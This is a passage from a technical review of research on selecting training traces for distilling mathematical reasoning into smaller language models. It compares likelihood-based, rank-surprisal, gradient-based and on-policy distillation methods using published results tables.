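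The students were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on about 63,000 examples, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, trained on about 66,000. The scores are averages over MATH and four tests of simpler word problems.

| One correct trace per problem | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own solution | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Random correction | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Most reachable correction | 79.0 | 80.0 |

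Selection added 2.4 points for Llama and 1.0 for DeepSeek-Math, and both students scored higher with it on every test. This is good evidence that some correct traces are more useful to a student than others and that the student's own probabilities can be used to identify some of the better ones. This comparison avoids two weaknesses of the previous ones, because all the corrections came from one teacher and the random selection was the same size.

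But the gains are modest, and Zhu and colleagues trained each copy in this comparison only once. They did repeat the training with three random seeds on a larger set of 88,900 examples, and the standard deviation of the average score was 0.4 points for Llama and 0.3 for DeepSeek-Math. If the control runs vary as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for Llama and 0.4 for DeepSeek-Math by chance alone. Llama's gain is about four times that standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek-Math's gain is a little over twice its standard deviation, so it is less certain.

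Llama's result also depends on the choice of window. Zhu and colleagues tried six windows and chose eight sentences because it scored best on the same five tests, averaging 79.0%. The average was 78.6% with 16 sentences, 78.2% with 32, 77.3% with the entire continuation, and about 77% with two or four sentences. A random pick averaged 76.6%, so the advantage of selection ranges from almost nothing to 2.4 points. Scoring the entire continuation, which is close to what GRAPE does, gained only 0.7 points.

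The eight sentences can also leave out the step that the student got wrong. In a published example, Alvin sells 100 marbles, 20% of them white and 30% black, and the student has correctly worked out that 50 have other colours. The correction then introduces "a clear equation-based framework" and restates the given quantities. These sentences average 2.15 nats per token, against 0.45 for the rest, but they contain no new mathematics, and the equation for the price comes only after the eight-sentence window. The two other published examples begin in much the same way. In such cases, the score may measure whether the student would set out a solution in that format rather than whether it could make the step it got wrong.

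### Error types matter more than selection

Sorting the errors made a bigger difference than choosing among the corrections. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the three kinds of instruction with one telling the teacher to make the smallest possible repair. The table gives Llama's averages.

| How the correction was chosen | Instruction fitted to the error | Same instruction for every error |
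|---|---|---|
| First eight sentences | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Whole continuation | 77.3 | 72.4 |

Without error profiling, scoring eight sentences instead of the whole continuation added only 0.5 points. Choosing the most familiar correction can't help much if none of the corrections is suitable. A student that always reaches the same wrong answer may need a different method, which five minimal repairs of its old method don't provide.

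The 6.1-point gain from profiling probably overstates its value, because the comparison is with minimal repairs, which worked less well than the teacher's own uncorrected solutions. Llama scored 75.9% after training on those solutions, and the whole method improved on that by 3.1 points.

LEMMA, a rival method that also trains on mistakes and their corrections, did better on MATH, the hardest test. With 88,900 examples each, LEMMA scored 48.8% and FPRT 46.2% with the Llama student, and 50.7% and 48.9% with DeepSeek-Math. FPRT's average over all five tests was higher, by 2.4 points with Llama and 1.8 with DeepSeek-Math, mainly because of the simpler word problems. LEMMA kept its lead on MATH when Zhu and colleagues restricted both methods to the same 12,217 original problems. In the control comparison, choosing reachable corrections raised DeepSeek-Math's MATH score by only 0.3 points. The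 benefit of reachability is therefore least certain on problems that need long chains of reasoning, which is where it should matter most if the argument from closeness is right.

FPRT also applies the answer filter before selecting for reachability, so the experiment shows that a correct answer is not enough to identify the best trace, but not that developers could stop checking answers. The filter left few problems without a correction, because the teacher's prompt included the right answer. Of the 63,062 problems on which Llama had failed at least once, 62,740 had at least one correction that passed.

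The teacher wrote its corrections with the answer in view, but they show no sign of the damage that Lee and colleagues found with answer-conditioned traces. Even randomly chosen corrections produced slightly better students than the teacher's unaided solutions. The teacher had to continue from the student's own work, which may have made it harder to begin by stating the answer. The training format also differed, in that 90% of the examples showed the student its wrong attempt along with the question.

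### Preferring evenly spread difficulty

A trace with low average surprisal can still contain a step that the student finds very unlikely. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-CoT*, therefore prefer traces whose difficulty is spread evenly. They compute the student's average surprisal for each step and score the trace by the negative variance of these values, so more even traces score higher. Steps at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 nats have a variance of zero, while steps at 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 nats have the same average but a variance of 0.32, so they score worse. Used alone, this measure would also give a perfect score to a trace with every step at 3 nats, even though the student would be very unlikely to write it.

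Jin and colleagues combine the likelihood of each step with a second measure, how much a trace lowers the student's perplexity on the right answer. This favours traces that help the student reach the answer, but it would also favour a trace that simply states it. Peng and colleagues use nearly the same quantity as a warning sign of rationalisation. Jin and colleagues reduce that risk by hiding the reference answer from the teacher. If the teacher's attempt fails, they reveal one of the marking criteria it missed and let the teacher try again.

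Their tasks require a model to learn new rules or facts from a long document and apply them. They started with 25,060 traces and removed those of abnormal length, then those that failed a language model's check of the answer and reasoning, which left 21,297. They used the student's probabilities only at the end, to choose one trace for each of 4,179 questions.

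## Whether the most familiar solution is the best one to learn from

Most of the selection rules described so far choose the trace to which the student assigns the highest probability, but the student may learn the least from such a familiar trace. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that balances familiarity against new information. To test it, they trained each of five students on traces from each of eleven teachers.

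### Fifty-five pairings

The students were base models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the teachers were reasoning models with 4 to 671 billion. Each teacher wrote three traces for each of 5,000 competition mathematics problems, which made three training sets. The researchers trained a separate copy of each student on each set, without removing traces that had wrong answers, and averaged the results. The table gives the students' accuracy over four mathematics tests, in percent, for eight of the teachers. The second column gives the teacher's own accuracy, and the remaining columns give the students' accuracy in order of student size.

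| Teacher | Own accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.2 | 26.4 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 71.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 92.3 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
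| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 18.2 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 14.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.3 | 33.3 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |

Neither size nor accuracy reliably predicted the best teacher. DeepSeek-R1, the largest teacher, came second for the Llama student and third for the 14-billion-parameter one, but sixth or seventh for the other three. Qwen3-30B, the most accurate, wasn't the best for any student. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, was the best for two students and within a point of the best for the others.

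Yang and colleagues' table only partly supports their conclusion that the value of a teacher's traces is "highly student-specific". DeepSeek-R1's rank depends on the student, but Phi-4 was the worst teacher for all five students, and using Qwen3-4B for every student would have lost only 0.3 points on average compared with picking the best teacher for each. Much of the difference between these data sets is therefore common to all the students.

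### Rank as well as probability

Surprisal depends only on the probability the student gives the token in the trace, not on how that token ranks against the alternatives. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.05. If one other token has 0.90, the token in the trace ranks second. If the student spreads its probability over many candidates, the same token could rank as low as nineteenth. The surprisal is 3.0 nats in both cases.

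A token's rank is one plus the number of tokens in the vocabulary to which the student gives a higher probability. Yang and colleagues propose that a good trace contains tokens with a high surprisal but a low rank number, meaning that the student would seldom write them but has them among its top candidates. Dividing rank by surprisal gives a low value for such tokens, as three invented examples show:

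| Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 400, clipped to 100 | 9.2 | 10.9 |

The ratio is high both for a token that the student already predicts and for one that is far from anything it would write. Averaging the ratio over the tokens of a real trace doesn't work, because tokens with almost no surprisal produce enormous values. In the researchers' data, the averages ran into the tens of millions. They therefore divide the sums:

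Rank-Surprisal Ratio = sum of min(rank, 100) ÷ sum of surprisal

A lower ratio is better. The limit of 100 keeps a few very high ranks from dominating the sum, since a vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. For example, one GPT-OSS-20B trace contains the note "Check no extra trick". For the Qwen2.5-7B student, these four tokens have ranks 153, 504, 18 and 1,414 and a total surprisal of 32.5 nats, so the ratio is 9.8 with the limit and 64 without it.

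The next table gives the averages per token for the same student and six of the teachers.

| Teacher | Surprisal | Clipped rank | Ratio | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 1.84 | 3.09 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 47.3 |
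| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

Traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same surprisal, so likelihood barely distinguishes them. QwQ-32B's tokens rank higher among the student's predictions, and the student trained on them scored 4.7 points higher. Magistral-Small's traces were the most familiar, but five other teachers produced better students.

### A simulated student with two habits

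A token can be improbable and still be one of the student's top choices. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated student that has a vocabulary of 50 tokens and two writing habits, a main one it follows 80% of the time and a minor one it follows 20% of the time. Under each habit, the student favours different tokens, and their probabilities fall steeply, from about 70% for the top token to about 14% for the next.

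The main habit's most likely token therefore has an overall probability of about 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. The minor habit's most likely token is a quarter as likely, at 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14, but it still ranks second in the whole vocabulary because the main habit's second most likely token has a probability of only 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.11.

The researchers then drew simulated traces from each habit, from the student's overall mixture, and from an unrelated source:

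| Source of the tokens | Surprisal | Rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main habit | 1.38 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Minor habit | 2.73 | 4.31 | 1.30 |
| The student's own mixture | 1.67 | 2.93 | 1.62 |
| Unrelated source | 4.73 | 11.57 | 2.23 |

Choosing the most likely text would favor the main habit, which the student already follows. The ratio is lowest for the minor habit, which a real student might have picked up from a small part of its pretraining text, such as discussions in which people check and revise their work. The simulation shows that the ratio can identify text from a minor habit, but it involves no training, so the evidence that such text is the best to train on has to come from the experiments with real students.

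### How well each measure predicts the results

For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the eleven data sets by various measures and compared each ranking with the student's accuracy after training on each set. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Measure | Average correlation (absolute value) |
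|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy on the tests | 0.23 |
| Share of traces with a right answer | 0.33 |
| Average surprisal | 0.49 |
| Local surprisal | 0.51 |
| Average length | 0.53 |
| Score based on length and words such as "check" and "perhaps" | 0.65 |
| Rank-Surprisal Ratio | 0.86 |

The local measure, adapted from the score by Just and colleagues, shows the student only the last few sentences. It did hardly better than ordinary surprisal.

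Dropping the minus signs from the correlations makes it possible to compare measures for which low is good with those for which high is good, but it also hides whether a correlation had the expected sign. One measure in the study, an estimate of how much each trace would reduce the loss on the test problems, had correlations between 0.19 and 0.59 for the individual students but an average of only 0.11. The average was lower because the researchers took it before dropping the signs, and the correlations were positive for some students and negative for others.

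Each correlation is also based on only eleven data points. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.86, and −0.2 to 0.85 for one of 0.49. Testing five students narrows these intervals less than five independent samples would, because all five trained on the same traces and ranked the teachers similarly.

The share of right answers varied only from 78% to 86% between teachers, so the study could not test what happens when most answers are wrong. The low figure for right answers therefore does not show that correctness is unimportant.

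Surprisal's moderate success is due to three unusual teachers. Phi-4 and the two GPT-OSS models wrote traces of about 2,600 to 3,800 tokens in a clipped style, while the other teachers averaged 8,800 to 13,100. Their traces had by far the highest surprisal and produced most of the weakest students. When the correlations are recomputed from the published scores without these three, low surprisal no longer goes with better students (the average correlation is about −0.1), while the correlation for the ratio is still about 0.7. Surprisal could detect traces that were very unlike what the student would write, but it could not rank the rest.

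The recomputed figures also differ between students. The correlation is about 0.4 for the 3-billion-parameter student, so more familiar traces still tended to be better, but about −0.7 for the 14-billion-parameter student, which tended to learn more from less familiar traces. These values are very rough because there were only eight teachers, but they fit the earlier finding that small models gain less than large ones from the traces of strong reasoners.

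How well the ratio works depends on the limit at which ranks are clipped. The average correlation is 0.86 with a limit of 100, 0.82 with 500, and 0.70 with either 50 or no limit. Yang and colleagues describe the ratio as robust to reasonable changes in the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the result for 50. When they used Qwen3-14B's probabilities to compute the ratio for every student, the correlation fell only to 0.79. Most of what the ratio measures here is therefore a property of the traces that does not depend on the student.

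### Choosing one trace out of 33

In a more practical test, the researchers pooled all 33 traces for each problem and compared rules for choosing one. The table gives the students' accuracy, averaged over three training runs, with the best single teacher for comparison.

| Student | Random | Lowest surprisal | Rated best by a language model | Lowest ratio | Best single teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
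| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 34.2 |

Selecting by the ratio beat random selection by 6 to 8 points for every student. Selecting by surprisal gained at most 3 points, and for one student it did slightly worse than random selection.

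As with the local score, most of the gain came from finding a good teacher. QwQ-32B had written 45% to 77% of the traces with the lowest ratio, and its traces alone would have given nearly the same results. Selecting traces by the ratio beat using the best single teacher for each student by half a point on average. When Yang and colleagues reduced the pool to seven teachers and left out QwQ-32B, selecting by the ratio still beat random selection, but it fell 0.4 and 2.0 points short of the best remaining teacher for the two students they tested. A developer who doesn't know which teacher is best still benefits from the ratio, since finding out by trial would mean training a student on each teacher's traces.

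Developers can also use the ratio to choose a teacher from a sample of 200 traces. With six candidates, this method selected Qwen3-30B for all five students. Qwen3-30B was the best teacher for three of them and fell 1.4 and 1.8 points short of the best for the other two. But it was also the most accurate of the six on its own test scores, so choosing the most accurate teacher would have given the same result. The published comparison doesn't include that rule.

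Discarding traces with wrong answers before choosing by the ratio did not help. The average over the five students fell from 51.3 to 50.7. Without the filter, 81% of the traces chosen for Qwen2.5-7B already had right answers, so filtering could have replaced only about a fifth of them. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which a competent model's wrong answers did little harm as training data.

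Training on one trace from every teacher for each problem, which gave eleven times as much data, sometimes worked better than any selection. It raised the Llama student's score from 28.5% to 41.5% but lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's from 78.6% to 72.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Llama model had less reasoning in its earlier training and so had more to learn.

### GRACE: measuring gradients

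A student's probabilities only indirectly indicate how training will change it. In *In Good Graces*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead measure the gradient, which describes the direction and strength of a trace's push on the student's parameters. Their score, GRACE, compares teachers rather than individual traces.

It uses 512 problems with four solutions each from one teacher. After compressing each gradient to 512 numbers, the method divides the problems into ten groups and compares each group with the other nine. For every direction in the compressed space, it computes

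mean squared gradient in the group ÷ (that direction's share of the other nine groups' gradients + a small constant)

and adds up the results. A lower total is better. Large gradients raise the total, since they mean that the student would have to change a lot. They raise it most when they point in a direction that the teacher's other solutions rarely share. GRACE is therefore lowest for a teacher whose solutions require modest changes and reinforce one another. Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that a closely related quantity limits how much one training step can depend on any single problem, which is a measure of memorisation.

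The researchers tested 15 teachers that write short solutions, each at eight sampling temperatures. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K, the correlation with the student's final accuracy was 0.86 for GRACE, 0.44 for the student's loss before training and 0.11 for the teacher's accuracy. The teacher with the best GRACE score produced a student 0.3 points below the best one. The gap was 5.4 points for the teacher chosen by loss and 7.7 for the most accurate teacher. On MATH, with a 3-billion-parameter student, the gap was 3.9 points for the teacher chosen by GRACE and 5.9 for the most accurate teacher. The researchers did not filter out wrong answers, and found that filtering made little difference.

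GRACE did much worse on the long traces of Yang and colleagues, where its correlation was 0.59. When they used it to choose among six teachers, it picked the same one as lowest surprisal for four of the five students. A likely reason, which Panigrahi and colleagues give themselves, is that repetition makes text predictable and so shrinks the gradients, which can make a repetitive teacher look better than it is. Long reasoning traces are far more repetitive than short solutions, and the same problem distorted the whole-trace likelihood score.

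### LARK: how fast the loss falls

A trace might be learnable if the student's loss on it falls quickly during training. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, build a score on this idea. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the loss L shrinks at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. Relative to the loss itself, the rate is

ρ = (length of the gradient)² ÷ L

If ρ stayed constant, the loss would decay exponentially at that rate. Computing a gradient for every trace is expensive, so the method replaces it with the squared error of the student's predictions. For one token, this is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the right token, plus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the wrong tokens. After some further approximations, the score of a trace is proportional to

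2 × (average squared error) − c × (average surprisal)

where c is the ratio of squared error to surprisal over all the candidate traces for that problem. A higher score is better.

For the same token with a probability of 0.05, the squared error depends on how the student distributes the remaining probability. The error is about 1.71 if the student gives 0.90 to a single wrong token, and about 0.95 if it spreads the remainder evenly over 19 wrong tokens. The surprisal is the same in both cases, so LARK gives a higher score when the student is confidently wrong. The squared error can't exceed 2, while surprisal has no upper limit, so extremely improbable tokens lower the score.

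This is close to the opposite of choosing by likelihood. On average, the student gave the tokens in LARK's chosen traces a probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the whole pool. Yang and colleagues had published the pool, which has 33 traces per problem. The table gives the average score over four tests when the student trains on one trace per problem. A problem counts as solved if any of five attempts is right.

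| Student | Random | Highest likelihood | Local score | Rank-Surprisal Ratio | LARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.4 | 46.4 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.0 | 13.2 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 32.4 | 41.1 |

LARK's lead is large but calls for caution, partly because one of the four tests is GPQA-Diamond. Five random guesses on each question of that test would include the right option 76% of the time, and every student in the study scored below that. Scores on this test may therefore depend mainly on how often a student answers in the required format.

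Yu and colleagues' students were also weaker than they should have been. After training on randomly chosen traces, their Qwen2.5-7B solved 64.7% of MATH-500 when given five attempts at each problem. Yang and colleagues got 82.8% from the same student, pool and selection rule, on a stricter measure that averages over single attempts. They trained for ten passes instead of five, with a higher learning rate. Yu and colleagues also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens, when the students wrote their answers. This would probably hurt students trained on long traces the most, because mathematical reasoning has to repeat symbols and numbers.

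Such a handicap could explain why the two studies directly contradict each other. LARK gives high scores to Phi-4 and both GPT-OSS models, and Yu and colleagues report that these teachers produced some of the best students on the AMC competition. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the same 7-billion-parameter student got its three lowest averages after training on the same traces. These three teachers have the shortest traces. Until someone tests LARK with longer training and ordinary decoding, its results are weak evidence that students should train on what they get confidently wrong.

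### Sentences likely for the teacher and unlikely for the student

A sentence the student finds unlikely might contain a reasoning step it lacks, or might just be odd. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, try to tell these apart by also measuring how likely the sentence is for the teacher. They fed each sentence of distilled models' answers back into the teacher and the original student, and took the geometric mean of the token probabilities under each. Sentences that were much more likely for the teacher than for the original student were more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Right answers also tend to come from easier problems, so this alone does not show that such sentences cause success.

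They then turned the observation into a selection rule. Among several responses by one teacher to the same problem, the rule picks the one with the most sentences whose probability under the teacher exceeds their probability under the student by some margin, which was 0.1 in their first experiment. With that margin, a sentence with probability 0.6 under the teacher and 0.3 under the student counts. The rule ignores sentences that are improbable even under the teacher, such as one with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001, because the difference is too small even though the teacher's probability is eighty times the student's.

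The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics tests.

| Teacher and student | Random | Highest likelihood | Most teacher sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.9 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

The new rule came first in all four settings, though its lead over likelihood ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 points. Length may explain much of the gain, because a longer response has more sentences of every kind. For the first pair, choosing the longest response gave 57.9%, which is 0.8 points below the new rule, and only that difference is left for the origin of the sentences to explain.

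### Where these results conflict with selection by likelihood

Differences between the teacher pools explain a good part of the disagreement. When a pool includes very unfamiliar teachers, such as the GPT-OSS models, choosing by likelihood helps because it avoids them. This is probably why it beat random selection for four of the five student models in Yang and colleagues' study. But it chooses poorly among the remaining teachers, because it favours the most predictable writers, such as Magistral-Small. The three teachers that Just and colleagues compared all wrote long traces, so there were no very unfamiliar teachers to exclude, and likelihood ranked the worst of the three first.

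Mixed teachers can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues used a single teacher in each pool and selecting by likelihood still did worse than random selection for two students. Just and colleagues, by contrast, had found that likelihood works well within one teacher's traces. Student size doesn't explain the mixed results, since there were 4-billion-parameter students among both the successes and the failures. Likelihood failed for two base models and worked for two models that had already had instruction training. Instruction training may matter, but the differences from random selection were only 0.3 to 1.1 points and could be chance.

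Student size seems to matter more when the choice is between teachers. In the recomputed figures from the 55 pairings, familiarity was an advantage for the smallest student and a disadvantage for the largest. Panigrahi and colleagues worked with students of at most 3 billion parameters, and their score still penalises text that would require large changes. But size made little difference when Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the same pool with the same settings. Selecting by likelihood did worse than selecting at random for both, by 1.2 points for the smaller student and 2.0 for the larger.

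The choice of test can also make results appear to conflict. In Yu and colleagues' results, likelihood selection did worse than random selection for all three students, but mostly because of the multiple-choice science questions, which account for 6.5 of the 7.8 points that the Llama student lost. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student did better with likelihood selection than with random selection on all three mathematics tests.

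In the one experiment that trained on science, Liu and colleagues found the reverse pattern with a 4-billion-parameter base student. Likelihood selection scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a point above random selection, but averaged 0.9 points below it on mathematics. Choosing responses with the most teacher sentences scored 42.9% on GPQA-Diamond and did best on all four mathematics tests.

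## Teaching on the student's own attempts

The selection rules in the last two sections choose among texts that another model or a person wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a problem, and the teacher scores every token of the attempt instead of writing a solution. The student therefore trains in the situations it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes, so it can learn to stop small deviations from compounding.

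### One step of the calculation

For each token in the attempt, the teacher computes the probability it would have given that token after the same problem and the same earlier text. The token's reward is

reward = ln p_teacher(token | problem, student's text so far) − ln p_student(token | problem, student's text so far)

Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The average reward over the student's own samples is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the student's predictions and the teacher's. Ordinary distillation minimises the forward KL, which averages over the teacher's text.

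Suppose the student is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and has written "3x =". It gives "15" a probability of 0.5 and "25" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.01. If the student writes "15", the reward is ln 0.95 − ln 0.5, or +0.64. If it writes "25", the reward is ln 0.01 − ln 0.4, or −3.69, so training strongly discourages the mistake.

Now suppose the student has written "25" and then writes "x = 25/3". That follows from the line above, so the student might give it a probability of 0.90 and the teacher 0.88. The reward is only −0.02, even though the answer is wrong.

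*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) gives a real example in which a question asks how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

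The idea is older than reasoning models. In 2010, Ross and colleagues proposed DAGGER, an algorithm in which a teacher evaluates the situations the student itself reaches. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues applied the approach to language models and compared several loss functions for it.

### Cheaper than more traces

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 traces from QwQ-32B, after which the student scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, on some 77,000 prompts, then raised its score to 70%. The teacher in this second stage was the finished Qwen3-8B, which is no larger than the student.

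The company estimated that the student would need about 2 million fixed traces to reach 70%. Training on them would take 9 times as much additional computing as on-policy distillation if the traces already existed, and 30 times as much if a teacher had to write them. These ratios rely on extrapolating a trend from 400,000 traces to 2 million. But the Qwen3 team had measured a similar reduction in computing relative to reinforcement learning. From a score of 55.0%, their student reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation.

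In both cases, the student had first trained on a teacher's traces, so on-policy distillation supplemented that training rather than replacing it. The method may also transfer a way of working more than solutions to particular problems. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, the model's AIME score came close to the teacher's.

The attempts have to come from the current version of the student. The company also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own responses, and the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company's explanation is that any finite sample differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model and make the rest of the data off-policy.

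Even when the student writes the text, the teacher may prefer a very different continuation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method works only if the two models have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher offers something the student has not already learned. The selection rules are meant to strike the same balance between familiar and new. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student and teacher preferred different tokens at only 14% of positions, and at about 63% of those, the teacher's preferred token was the student's second or third choice.

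### The same model as teacher and student

On-policy self-distillation needs no separate teacher. One copy of the model attempts the problem, and a second copy, with extra information in its prompt such as a solution or an error message, scores the attempt. DAIL also uses a copy with the solution in its prompt, but that copy writes the traces in advance.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The student wrote several programs per problem, and the researchers ran them on a random half of the tests. The self-teacher's prompt then contained one of the student's successful programs for that problem or, if there was none, the error output from the failed attempt. The self-teacher recomputed the token probabilities for the original attempt without writing anything itself,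 and training moved the student's predictions toward those probabilities.

In a small example, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its attempt included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the self-teacher's probabilities dropped mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range.

| Training | Accuracy on all tests (%) |
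|---|---|
| None | 27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on right and wrong results | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's correct programs | 42.7 |
| Self-distillation on the student's attempts | 48.8 |

Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's correct programs, which is the usual answer filter, scored 6.1 points lower than self-distillation, despite using the same source of information and twice as many generated programs. Self-distillation could have had an advantage because its self-teacher improves during training, but a student with a frozen self-teacher also reached 48.8% at its best. The experiment's main weakness is that the student was trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with only some of the tests hidden, so it provides little evidence about new problems.

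In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher an expert's answer instead. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions whose answers came without reasoning. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% with self-distillation and fell to 23.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, which also made the model's responses 29% shorter. On a task of choosing software tools, training on text the self-teacher had written in advance worked less well than scoring the student's own attempts, so the quality of the teacher does not explain the whole benefit.

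Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and its results depended on how well the model could use the extra information. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion. Student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." although they had been given no such text, which is a mild form of the problem with answer-conditioned traces.

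### Agreement on attempts that fail

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher's scores to show where an attempt goes wrong. Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether they do. Qwen3-8B made 1,024 attempts at mathematics problems, and Qwen3-32B scored them. For each token, Ma computed

d = e^(−r) − 1 + r, where r = ln p_student − ln p_teacher

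This is zero if the probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The models count as agreeing if d is at most 0.15, which means the teacher's probability is about 0.55 to 1.65 times the student's. The table gives the share of all tokens in each category.

| | Attempt ends right (%) | Attempt ends wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree on the token | 24.6 | 67.8 |
| Models disagree | 1.6 | 6.0 |

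About two thirds of all tokens were in failed attempts and were also tokens on which the models agreed. Of the tokens on which they agreed, 73% were in failed attempts. These figures are high partly because 64% of the student's attempts failed and these were on average 60% longer than the successful ones, so they contained 74% of all tokens.

The student and teacher agreed on 94% of the tokens in successful attempts and 92% of those in failed ones, so agreement barely predicts whether an attempt will succeed. The teacher's ability does not explain this, because the figures were still close, at 94% and 93%, on problems that the teacher had solved four times out of four. A Qwen2.5 student and teacher gave nearly the same overall result.

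When the teacher and student agree on a token in a failed attempt, the reward is near zero, so their agreement does little direct harm. Many of these tokens are also valid, such as the algebra before a mistake. But most of a failed attempt gives the student no correction, and the teacher's scores do not show where the correction should go.

Ma then trained students in three ways, with two runs of each. Training on all attempts gave an average accuracy of 76.2%, and training only on attempts with right answers gave 75.2%. A version that also raised the probability of right attempts relative to wrong ones gave 77.0%. The test had 512 problems, so these differences amount to a few problems each. Filtering by answer therefore made no clear difference, even when the student had written every trace. None of the methods consistently reduced agreement on failed attempts.

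The paper offers no tested remedy. It argues that the teacher's local score and the final result can't show where an error occurred, because both may be the same for a token before the mistake and a token after it. A remedy would need labels for individual steps, teacher continuations from different points in the attempt, or a comparison that finds where right and wrong attempts at the same problem diverge.

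*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about such remedies. A teacher continued 85 failed attempts by a student at problems the teacher could usually solve. As the teacher was given more of the student's text, the share of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. But when the researchers asked the teacher to list the errors in the same text, the errors it named were about as likely to be real however long the text was. This doesn't show how many errors it missed, but a teacher can evidently recognise some mistakes that it would otherwise build on.

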